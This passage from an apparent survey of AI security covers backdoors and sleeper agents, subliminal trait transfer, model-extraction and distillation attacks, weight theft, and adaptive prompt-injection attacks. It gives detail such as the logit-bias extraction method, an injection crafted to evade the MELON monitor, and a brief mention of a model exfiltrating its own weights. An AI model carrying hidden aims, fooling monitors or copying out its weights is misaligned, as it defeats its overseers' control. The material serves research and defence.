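Goldwasser and colleagues considered remedies that do not require finding the backdoor. A buyer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, but producing the proof takes much more computation than the training. Further training by the buyer may not help, because a trainer can make signature backdoors that survive it. The noise in randomised smoothing can neutralise a backdoor if the buyer knows how large the attacker's changes are, but an attacker who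 knows how much noise the buyer will add can prepare larger changes.

### Backdoors and aims that nobody planted

*Sleeper Agents* is useful to safety research only if a planted backdoor resembles a hidden aim that arises unintentionally in training. The two are similar in some respects. A test will miss either one if it never creates the conditions that trigger it. Backdoors are thought to survive safety training because the training examples fail to bring out the behaviour, and that explanation applies whether or not someone planted it.

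Some detection methods carry over as well. TrojAI's evaluators kept finding models that detectors flagged as suspicious even though nobody had tampered with them. These models had learned shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit much like planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call them "natural trojans". Because TrojAI's purpose was to detect sabotage, these were false alarms, but a safety researcher would count them as discoveries. They are still weak evidence about hidden aims, because a model can learn a mistaken association without having a plan.

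The analogy is weakest where an experiment relies on knowing the trigger. TrojAI's evaluators trained linear probes, like those in Anthropic's safeguards, to detect trojan behaviour from a language model's internal activity. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the probes averaged 0.998 when the bad output always came straight after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. But training the probes required labelled examples with and without the trigger, which nobody has for an aim they don't know about. The trigger for such an aim might also be something more diffuse than a phrase, such as signs that no one is checking the model's work.

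An aim that nobody planted may be harder than a backdoor to keep out of the next model, but easier to detect. Investigators can trace a planted backdoor to a supplier or a web page and exclude that source next time. An aim that came from the training procedure itself might well return when the procedure is run again. However, a human attacker can choose a trigger to defeat a known detector or hide it with a secret key, and ordinary training does neither. The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues is therefore no reason to think that an aim nobody planted would be impossible to find.

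The biggest disagreement is over how a model would acquire a hidden aim. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues finished installing the bad behaviour before they started the safety training. Sceptics can reply that in a real model a bad aim would develop during safety training, which would correct it before it became established. But that would happen only if the aim affected behaviour that the training penalises, and the worry is about aims that do not. The paper shows what may happen once a model has a hidden aim, but not how likely a model is to acquire one, so it cannot settle the disagreement.

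### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Inspecting the training data carefully may not prevent all these problems, because of an effect called subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats. They then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers and discard any answer that contains anything else. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without telling it that it loves cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then answers "cat" much more often than before.

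Even with no attacker involved, a developer who trains a new model on text from an older one could pass on a trait that nobody had noticed. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors also spread this way, so an attacker might use the effect deliberately.

Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for the case in which teacher and student start from the same weights θ. In simplified form, let the teacher's weights be θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gives it the trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each weight. One step of training the student to imitate the teacher moves its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

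Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject, even lists of numbers, therefore tends to pull the student towards the teacher's weights. The argument does not say how strong the pull is, or whether it will be enough to transfer a particular trait.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They studied LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights W₀ fixed and adds a correction built from two thin matrices, W = W₀ + (α/r)BA. The rank r limits how complicated the correction can be, and α scales it. In one experiment, the student's answers mentioned wolves 8.9 per cent of the time before training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers. After training, they did so 1.0 per cent of the time at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the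 weights. It also mostly disappeared when they tested the student without the standard opening instruction used throughout its training. At rank 32, only about 13 per cent of answers then mentioned wolves.

The effect is probably not just an artefact of LoRA. It appears reliably in OpenAI's models, although OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports the effect without LoRA, and between models that do not share initial weights, training data, size or architecture. One of its two set-ups gives the student the teacher's probabilities for every token, far more information than a poisoner could put in a published dataset. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed chains of models, each trained on the last one's output, and found that once a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly in later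 ones.

For now, defenders have some advantages. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) discusses studies in which shuffling the numbers within each answer or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, so an attacker would want to know which model the victim will fine-tune. That is easy to guess when many companies build on a few open models.

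The attacker may not even need to generate data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a technique in which researchers give a model a trait, use the model to score existing examples, and keep the ones that agree with it best. A reviewer who read those examples one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them, because the bias is in the selection.

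## Model theft

People use "model theft" for three different acts. In distillation, a rival collects a model's answers and trains its own model to give similar ones, without learning the original's weights. Companies do this to save money, and several American AI developers have accused Chinese rivals of stealing from them in this way. In model extraction, an attacker calculates the weights, or other secrets, from the answers. Someone can also copy the file that contains the weights, by breaking into a server or bribing an employee.

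Copying the model file gives a thief the whole model. Extraction can recover exact numbers from a model, but has recovered complete models only when they were small. Distillation works on models of any size but produces an imitation, which may be worse than the original and may differ from it in ways the distiller never notices.

### Solving for the weights

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how easily an attacker can extract a simple model from a service that sells its predictions. Their simplest target was logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no questions such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the model's probability of "yes" is

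p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. An attacker can reverse this step, because the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) equals w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Each probability that the service returns therefore gives one linear equation. The model has three unknowns, w₁, w₂ and b, so three queries are enough. Suppose the answers are as follows.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | log(p/(1 − p)) | What the attacker learns |
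|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1.0 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1.0 | w₁ + b = 1, so w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.182 | −1.5 | w₂ + b = −1.5, so w₂ = −0.5 |

An attacker who has copied a model can get predictions from it without paying the owner. Copying a logistic regression with d inputs takes d + 1 queries, however much data its owner used to train it. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average for the ones they tested, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's platform at the time.

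An attacker can copy a neural network, which does not reduce to linear equations, by training a second network until its probabilities match the original's. For a small network with 2,225 weights, 2,225 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.7 per cent of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96 per cent. As a defence, a service can withhold probabilities and return only "yes" or "no", but researchers still copied several kinds of model with more than 99 per cent agreement, sometimes using 100 times as many queries.

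An extracted copy can serve as the substitute in a transfer attack, and it also makes some privacy attacks easier. Earlier researchers had reconstructed recognisable faces from a facial-recognition model by querying it, but recovering the faces of all 40 people in its training data this way would have taken about 800,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to extract an approximate copy of the model, then recovered all 40 faces from the copy.

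### One layer of a commercial language model

Nobody can extract a large language model this way, because it has billions of weights in many layers that are not linear. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, attacked only the last layer, which is linear. It turns h internal numbers, written g, into a score for each of the l tokens in the model's vocabulary:

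z = Wg,

where W is a table of weights with l rows and h columns. The vocabulary is much larger than the number of internal values. One version of LLaMA, for instance, has 32,000 tokens and an h of 8,192.

Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of only h columns of W. In a toy model with three tokens and two internal numbers, every list of scores is a point on the same plane in three-dimensional space. Answers to two unrelated prompts determine the plane, and a third adds nothing new. An attacker can send random prompts to a real model and count how many answers it takes before further ones add nothing new. That count is h, the model's width, which usually gives some idea of its total size. A standard matrix calculation then recovers W multiplied by an unknown h-by-h matrix.

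Commercial services did not show customers the score of every token. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, for example to discourage a word. The researchers added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that was normally most likely. They then subtracted the bias to find how each of the four tokens' true scores compared with that token's score, and repeated this until they had covered every token.

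| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct. To protect the weights, the researchers did not try to recover the layer from the two GPT-3.5 models.

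The attack recovers very little of a model, only its last layer. In the largest LLaMA model that Carlini and colleagues tested, that layer holds about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4 per cent. They saw no obvious way to recover earlier layers and no immediate practical use for the last one. They wanted to show that someone could steal exact information from a commercial language model, which no one had done before.

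The researchers warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Stopping customers from using biases and log-probabilities in the same query makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing biases altogether would be more thorough, but some customers use them to control a model's output.

### Accusations of distillation

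Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model in breach of its terms of use. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had done this. In a February 2026 memo to a US congressional committee, quoted by TechInformed, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. Google complained that month of a campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

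In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is good training data for a model that reasons step by step. Others had Claude grade answers, so it served as a reward model.

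Anthropic said it identified the laboratories from IP addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax allegedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Later allegations were larger. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June Anthropic accused people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. By September it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, from just over 3,500 accounts, an average of roughly 43,000 each, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that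 Anthropic linked the accounts because they used the same fixed prompt to draw out Claude's reasoning. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their customers' conversations to Claude and keeping the answers as training data. If that is true, people who thought they were talking to a Chinese chatbot were having their messages, some of them sensitive, sent to an American company.

### Getting at hidden reasoning

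Many developers hide their models' step-by-step reasoning from customers, partly because rivals could train on it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes an attempt to extract this hidden reasoning. OpenAI sends the encrypted reasoning to the customer's computer, which returns it with the next request, so that OpenAI does not have to store it. The attackers copied an encrypted block from one conversation into another and asked the model there to decrypt it and write it out.

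Without breaking the encryption, the attackers tried to make a system that was allowed to read the secret repeat it to someone who was not. This is another confused deputy attack. OpenAI counted 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, but did not say how many succeeded. It attributed a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for that link.

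### Replies, and what the evidence can show

Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made the broadest accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies, said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

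The same week, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry accused Washington of double standards and promised countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. Moonshot had already denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. In private talks that month, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in *The Straits Times*.

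The ministry is right that the technique is common and not in itself illegal. That does not answer the complaint about fake accounts, but using them is mostly a breach of contract. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard practice begins, and The Decoder was openly amused that Google and OpenAI, of all companies, were complaining of data theft.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents. It found that Chinese companies and universities use American models' answers to train their own models, and that Beijing encourages distillation. This evidence, which does not rely on the American companies' claims, shows that the practice is widespread, but not that any particular accusation is true.

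Anthropic's evidence is mainly about who sent the queries. Outsiders cannot check it without the company's records, although Anthropic describes the kinds of data investigators would normally use. The evidence shows much less about how far the accused companies benefited. An exchange count measures how much text a rival collected, and the rival might throw most of it away. Measuring the benefit would require training the same model with and without the collected answers, and only the accused companies have the data for that. Reuters reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips, which is hard to reconcile with the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy.

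The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but this cannot be right for the original R1, which came out in early 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions.

Later reports have not settled the matter. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* cites anonymous sources who say the two companies relied heavily on OpenAI's newest model, but notes that nobody has published technical records to support this. It also reports Anthropic's estimate that new defences had cut the data distillers collected from Claude by 90 to 99 per cent. The same sources say the distillers then moved to OpenAI, so one company's defences may redirect them to another's models.

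### Do safeguards survive copying?

Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. OpenAI makes a similar argument about extracted reasoning in The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Anthropic published no measurements to support its claim, but part of it follows from how the safeguards work. Separate classifiers that screen a chatbot's conversations stay on the developer's servers, so a rival who trains on the chatbot's answers does not get them. But the chatbot's refusals are among its answers, and a new model trained on them will learn to refuse similar requests. If the distiller removes the refusals or never asks anything forbidden, the new model probably won't learn to refuse.

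The same safeguards limit what a distiller can take. If Claude refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, its answers contain no explanation to copy. A distilled model is more likely to gain general skill at coding and reasoning, which its users could apply to harmful tasks without the original's restrictions. The danger depends on what safeguards the new developer adds. Tests of the finished models could show how dangerous they are, and anyone could run these tests on models with published weights.

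### Copying the file

Copying the weights avoids all of these difficulties. Carlini and colleagues note that companies typically store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits. At 8 bits, a model with 65 billion weights takes up 65 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about nine minutes.

The most widely used guide to preventing model theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The report identifies 38 ways to steal weights and judges which kinds of attacker could use each one, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report then defines five security levels (SL), each matched to a stronger attacker than the last.

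| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

SL4 and SL5 involve the same agencies but differ in how many resources those agencies will devote to one target. A state that badly wants a model can commit large teams for years, recruit staff inside the company and use techniques that are not yet publicly known. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn SL5 into detailed requirements, claims only that the resulting system "could plausibly thwart" such an operation. Some doubt that anyone can protect a model for years against such an attacker while using it every day.

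A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, said that laboratories do not publicly disclose which security level they have reached. The speaker added that some developers still kept model weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, though this was likely to become rarer. Security Level 5 (SL5) remains a goal, and Nevo calls for a national programme to reach it in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo also warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers who have few resources.

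Even if a developer protects a model's weights, attackers could still steal the knowledge of how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to training methods and design know-how, listing 44 ways to steal them and defining another five security levels. A developer can keep weights in a few guarded places, but know-how is spread across documents, code and employees' memories, and an employee can reveal some of it in a short conversation.

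### Why safety researchers worry about theft

When someone steals a model's weights, the developer loses money and can no longer screen conversations with the stolen copy, ban accounts, limit queries or withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. The thief can also train the model to stop refusing. Almost every safeguard against misuse described so far, from refusal training to classifiers, depends on the developer controlling the computer that runs the model.

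*Securing AI from exfiltration* lists larger dangers. A government could use a stolen model for war and surveillance and eventually build a stable totalitarian state. An AI system could also copy out its own weights, in which case the attacker is the model itself.

Fear of theft may also speed up a race between developers. Suppose a laboratory is a year ahead of its rivals and is willing to use four months of that lead for extra safety tests. If it expects a rival to steal its weights, it may decide that it can't spare the time, because the theft would erase its lead. Good security makes it easier to be cautious, because the laboratory can run the tests and still be eight months ahead.

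But security also slows research when researchers cannot freely copy or inspect the weights, so a laboratory in a close race has a reason to put off strict controls. Accusations of theft can add to the pressure. Anthropic cites distillation as a reason to restrict China's access to advanced chips, while China's government calls the accusations an attempt to suppress competition and threatens to retaliate. Each side could reasonably read the other's policy as a reason to hurry. The strength of these effects is mostly a matter of judgement, since nobody can observe what laboratories would have done if their weights had been safe.

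### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Keeping a model secret protects it from theft but also keeps outside researchers from checking it. Carlini and colleagues chose their five OpenAI models because those were the only commercial models they had advance permission to attack. At OpenAI's request, they withheld the widths of the GPT-3.5 models. Both sides acted responsibly, but the company being examined decided what outsiders could test and publish.

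Measures against distillation restrict researchers too. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, suggests that Google probably hid Gemini's reasoning because it feared distillation. Researchers had already built prominent work on that reasoning. To detect distillation, Anthropic looks for large numbers of repetitive prompts aimed at one narrow ability, but researchers carefully studying jailbreaks or bias would send similar prompts. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational and security-research accounts because distillers often posed as legitimate users of such accounts.

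The US agencies recommend that developers subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. If a developer wrongly suspects a researcher, the researcher could unknowingly publish false conclusions about the model. Developers could reduce this risk by registering research accounts and exempting them, but researchers would then need the developer's approval, and distillers would try harder to get such accounts.

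Outsiders can also help protect a developer's secrets. Tom's Hardware reports that independent researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, and got weaker models to write out the encrypted reasoning of stronger ones from the same company. The companies acknowledged the researchers' report, and afterwards the researchers could no longer repeat the attack.

Some checks, such as training probes on a model's activations or searching its weights for backdoors, require more than the ability to query the model. A developer can allow these checks without releasing the weights by letting approved outsiders run them on its servers. This is probably the best compromise for the most capable models, but everyone who gets access is a potential insider threat, so the developer has a security reason to keep the group small. It also has a commercial reason to exclude its critics.

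Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so theft of those weights is not a concern. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had already released. Open models have also made possible much of the research on attacks, including the image attacks on aligned chatbots and most studies of subliminal learning. Anyone can repeat such experiments without asking the developer, and can publish the results even if they are embarrassing.

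Once a developer publishes a model, it cannot recall the copies, even if researchers discover a dangerous ability a year later. Anthropic makes this point about distilled models in particular, arguing that a rival who publishes one spreads the copied abilities beyond any government's control. Open models also only partly replace access to closed ones, because a company's best model may have abilities and flaws that no open model shares.

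Developers could release some secrets later, when they matter less. OpenAI let Carlini and colleagues publish the widths of ada and babbage because it had retired those models. It could also safely publish the weights of models that old, which would let outsiders check past claims about them. Delayed release would work less well for a model that can help someone make a weapon, because the model could still do so after the developer had replaced it.

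## How defences are tested and whether they are improving

Secrecy can make a defence look stronger than it is, because outsiders have to guess how to attack it. Security engineers therefore follow a rule from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 about military codes, that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. The system can still rely on a secret password, because a leaked password is much easier to replace than a design that thousands of people use.

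Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, applied this rule to machine learning. They define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified. The attacker may use full knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker may adapt the attack again.

Testing a defence only on old attacks leaves out the attacker's chance to adapt to it. A filter that blocks every published jailbreak may detect little more than the usual wording of such prompts. An attacker has to find only one method that works, while a defender has to show that there are none. When an attack fails, you can't tell from the result alone whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak.

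Even with several good attacks, testers can add up the results wrongly. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on images 1 to 5 of a set of ten, and another fools it on images 6 to 10. Accuracy is 50 per cent under either attack, but an attacker who picks the better attack for each image reduces it to zero. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting the lower figure, which is

the average over images of [ the lowest accuracy that any attack achieves on that image ].

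### Image classifiers in 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from ICLR 2018 whose developers claimed robustness to white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven seemed strong because they interfered with the gradient that the usual attacks follow.

Rounding is a simple way to do this. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth before it classifies an image. Moving a value from 0.48 to 0.47 has no effect, because both round to 0.5. The gradient is zero, so an attack that relies on it has no direction to follow. But the classifier is as easy to fool as before, since moving the value to 0.44 does change what it rounds to. The attacker can get round the defence by running the classifier with the rounding in place but calculating the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. This gradient is slightly wrong but usually good enough.

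Other defences altered each image at random before classifying it, so that an attack prepared for one version failed on the next. Athalye and colleagues attacked these defences by averaging the gradient over many random versions. The developers of one such defence had dismissed an attack of this kind as "computationally impossible", but it cut their classifier's accuracy from 32.8 per cent to zero.

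The researchers broke six defences completely, leaving accuracy between 0 and 9 per cent, and broke a seventh partly. The two that held up were forms of adversarial training, and their developers had made fairly modest claims. One of the broken defences had reported 80 per cent accuracy under attack when combined with adversarial training. The true figure was 30 per cent. This was worse than adversarial training achieved alone, because the developers had trained their model against a weak attack.

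Some results suggest that a test of a defence is flawed. An attacker who sees only a model's outputs should not do better than one who has the weights, and an attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed. If an experiment finds otherwise, the attack probably isn't working properly.

Researchers took much of this advice. Hardly anyone tested defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, but by 2020 nearly everyone who published defences at the main conferences did. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) then examined 13 recent defences and circumvented all of them, finding that most added no robustness.

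The developers had often borrowed an attack that broke some earlier defence, without adjusting it to their own. Others chose a poor loss function for their attack. An attack searches for the input with the highest loss, but in some of these tests a high loss didn't reliably mean a wrong answer, so even a perfect search could have failed. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. But no single attack worked on all 13 defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They contacted every team, and all but one replied and agreed that the attacks worked.

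Cherry-picking doesn't explain these results. Athalye and colleagues examined every defence at one conference that met their criteria. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences to illustrate different ideas, before they knew which would fail, and published every case.

### Language models in 2025

Research on language models then returned to the older testing habits. Many teams test their defences on a published list of old attacks, or run a general-purpose attack with little computing power. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to 12 of these defences and broke most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. The developers of most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero.

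Three of the defences add wording to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four put a separate filter around the model, and two depend on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. The automated attacks all use the same loop of proposing prompts, scoring how close each one comes to succeeding, and using the best to propose more. One version follows gradients, which is still unreliable with text. Another uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. A third is an evolutionary search, in which one language model rewrites promising prompts and another grades the results from 1 to 10. The researchers also ran a competition for human attackers.

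The table compares the search with AgentDojo's standard injection, a fixed template. Each figure is the percentage of 80 test cases in which the attack worked.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
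| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who tested a defence this way would have reported perfect protection no matter what the defence did.

PIGuard did best on Gemini, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74 to 39 per cent. Nasr and colleagues say the defences based on wording offer no improvement over an undefended model. This fits the Gemini results better than those for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75 to 47 per cent. The search could make up to 800 attempts on each case but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. The researchers believe a bigger budget, such as several parallel searches,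 would also give a high success rate on GPT-5 Mini, but they report no test of this.

Knowing how a defence works helps an attacker, as tests of MELON show. MELON runs an agent once with the user's request and again with a request to summarise whatever the agent's tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON flags it, because the action probably came from the documents rather than the user. On one open model, the search beat MELON 76 per cent of the time without a description of how it worked. Given a full description, the search found an injection that instructed any system doing a summary to ignore the malicious instructions. The agent then misbehaved only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent.

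More than 500 people entered the competition. In each of the 29 scenarios that the search also attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. This comparison favours people, because many participants could try each scenario and the search had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search did.

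Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs, which fix an agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results are therefore evidence against defences that need a model to recognise or resist an attack, but much weaker evidence about designs that limit what a successful attack can do. The researchers also let their attack search use each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker would seldom see. They wanted to know whether the defences worked at all, rather than how hard they were to break. They still recommend filters for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

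### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Better testing may not be enough. Rando and colleagues argue that the problems themselves have become harder as the field has moved from classifiers to language models, and that another decade of work could bring no meaningful progress.

Unlearning, which means removing something from a trained model, shows how definitions have become vaguer. It used to mean removing the influence of one training example, and it succeeded exactly when nobody could distinguish the result from a model that had never seen the example. Developers now want a model to unlearn a whole subject, such as how to make biological weapons, and still be good at virology. No set of training examples contains all of the dangerous knowledge and nothing else, so researchers have no ideal model to compare theirs with.

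Models meant to resist fine-tuning show why solutions are harder to find. Their developers want to publish the weights while preventing anyone from training the models to do harm. An attacker using adversarial examples against an image classifier controls only the input, but an attacker with published weights can change all of them as well as the input. Nobody expects image classifiers to withstand this, because an attacker who can retrain one can simply make it inaccurate. Researchers have broken many of the proposed defences by changing weights and prompts together.

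Evaluation has suffered most visibly in membership inference, where an attacker tries to find out whether a record was in the training data. Researchers can check such an attack on a small classifier by retraining it without the record and comparing the two versions, but retraining a large language model is far too expensive, and developers seldom disclose the training data. It may also be unclear what counts as a member, because a model trained on reviews and Wikipedia can reproduce much of the plot of Harry Potter even if the book was not in its training data.

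A similar problem affects the language models that researchers use to judge whether an answer is harmful. If a defence filters answers with a model much like the judge, the two will tend to miss the same harmful answers, and the defence will get a nearly perfect score.

Rando and colleagues also discuss four objections to their position. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have moved from toy versions to real ones. This may well be true, but it explains the lack of measurable progress rather than showing that progress has been made.

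Jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than classification errors, because a classifier has to recognise guacamole and never mistake a cat for it, while a chatbot only has to avoid explaining how to make explosives, whatever the context. But a chatbot can express that explanation in a great many ways, and an attacker can assemble it from answers to harmless-looking questions.

Developers might also accept that no safeguard is secure and combine several to make failure unlikely. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users, but they worry that outsiders cannot properly test systems that are complicated and kept secret, and that developers may then overestimate how well they understand their own security.

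The strongest objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that this is mostly progress against average attacks. They say models have barely improved against the worst attacks, and most can still produce harmful answers. But this reply leaves out how much more work some attacks now take. Anthropic's paid attackers, for example, found far fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt in its newer classifiers than in its first ones. These attackers adapted to what they saw instead of running through a list of old jailbreaks, so the results are better evidence than most published success rates. Outsiders can't repeat the test, however, because the safeguards run on Anthropic's own servers. Rando and Nicholas Carlini both work at Anthropic, so their pessimism doesn't simply come from a lack of access.

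### Simpler questions, or a price for each attack

Rando and colleagues want researchers to state whether each paper demonstrates a real danger or studies a scientific question, and to choose problems precise enough to measure for the scientific papers. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* and discussed remedies in more detail.

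They start from what a robustness test can establish. Let δ* be the largest change in a model's output that any permitted attack could cause. Nobody can usually calculate δ* exactly, but attacks and proofs give limits on either side:

largest change that a known attack causes ≤ δ* ≤ largest change that a proof allows.

For small image classifiers, these limits can be close enough together to be informative. For language models, automated attacks are weak, so the lower limit is too low, and proofs don't scale to such large models. The old warning signs are also less useful. An attack that can change an image by any amount should always fool a classifier, so a failure means the test is faulty. But automated attacks on language models often fail even when their changes to the input are unrestricted.

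Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to test each type of harm separately, because benchmarks tend to combine very different harms in one score. Some benchmarks, for example, count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure of robustness, although some developers never trained their models to refuse it. Such a model reproduces the text for anyone who asks, without an attack, and scores badly because of its developer's choice. Schwinn and colleagues also want academics to work on open models that others can retest, and to compare results on shared leaderboards, instead of competing to break the newest commercial chatbot.

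*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the broad benchmarks but plots how the share of harmful requests that have succeeded grows with the average computation spent on each request so far. Security engineers often describe a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. A success rate after ten attempts doesn't show this effort, because one attempt may take a hundred times as much computation as another.

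Suppose an attacker has ten harmful requests and tries each one until it succeeds or has failed three times. One attack method uses 5 trillion operations per attempt and another uses 50 trillion.

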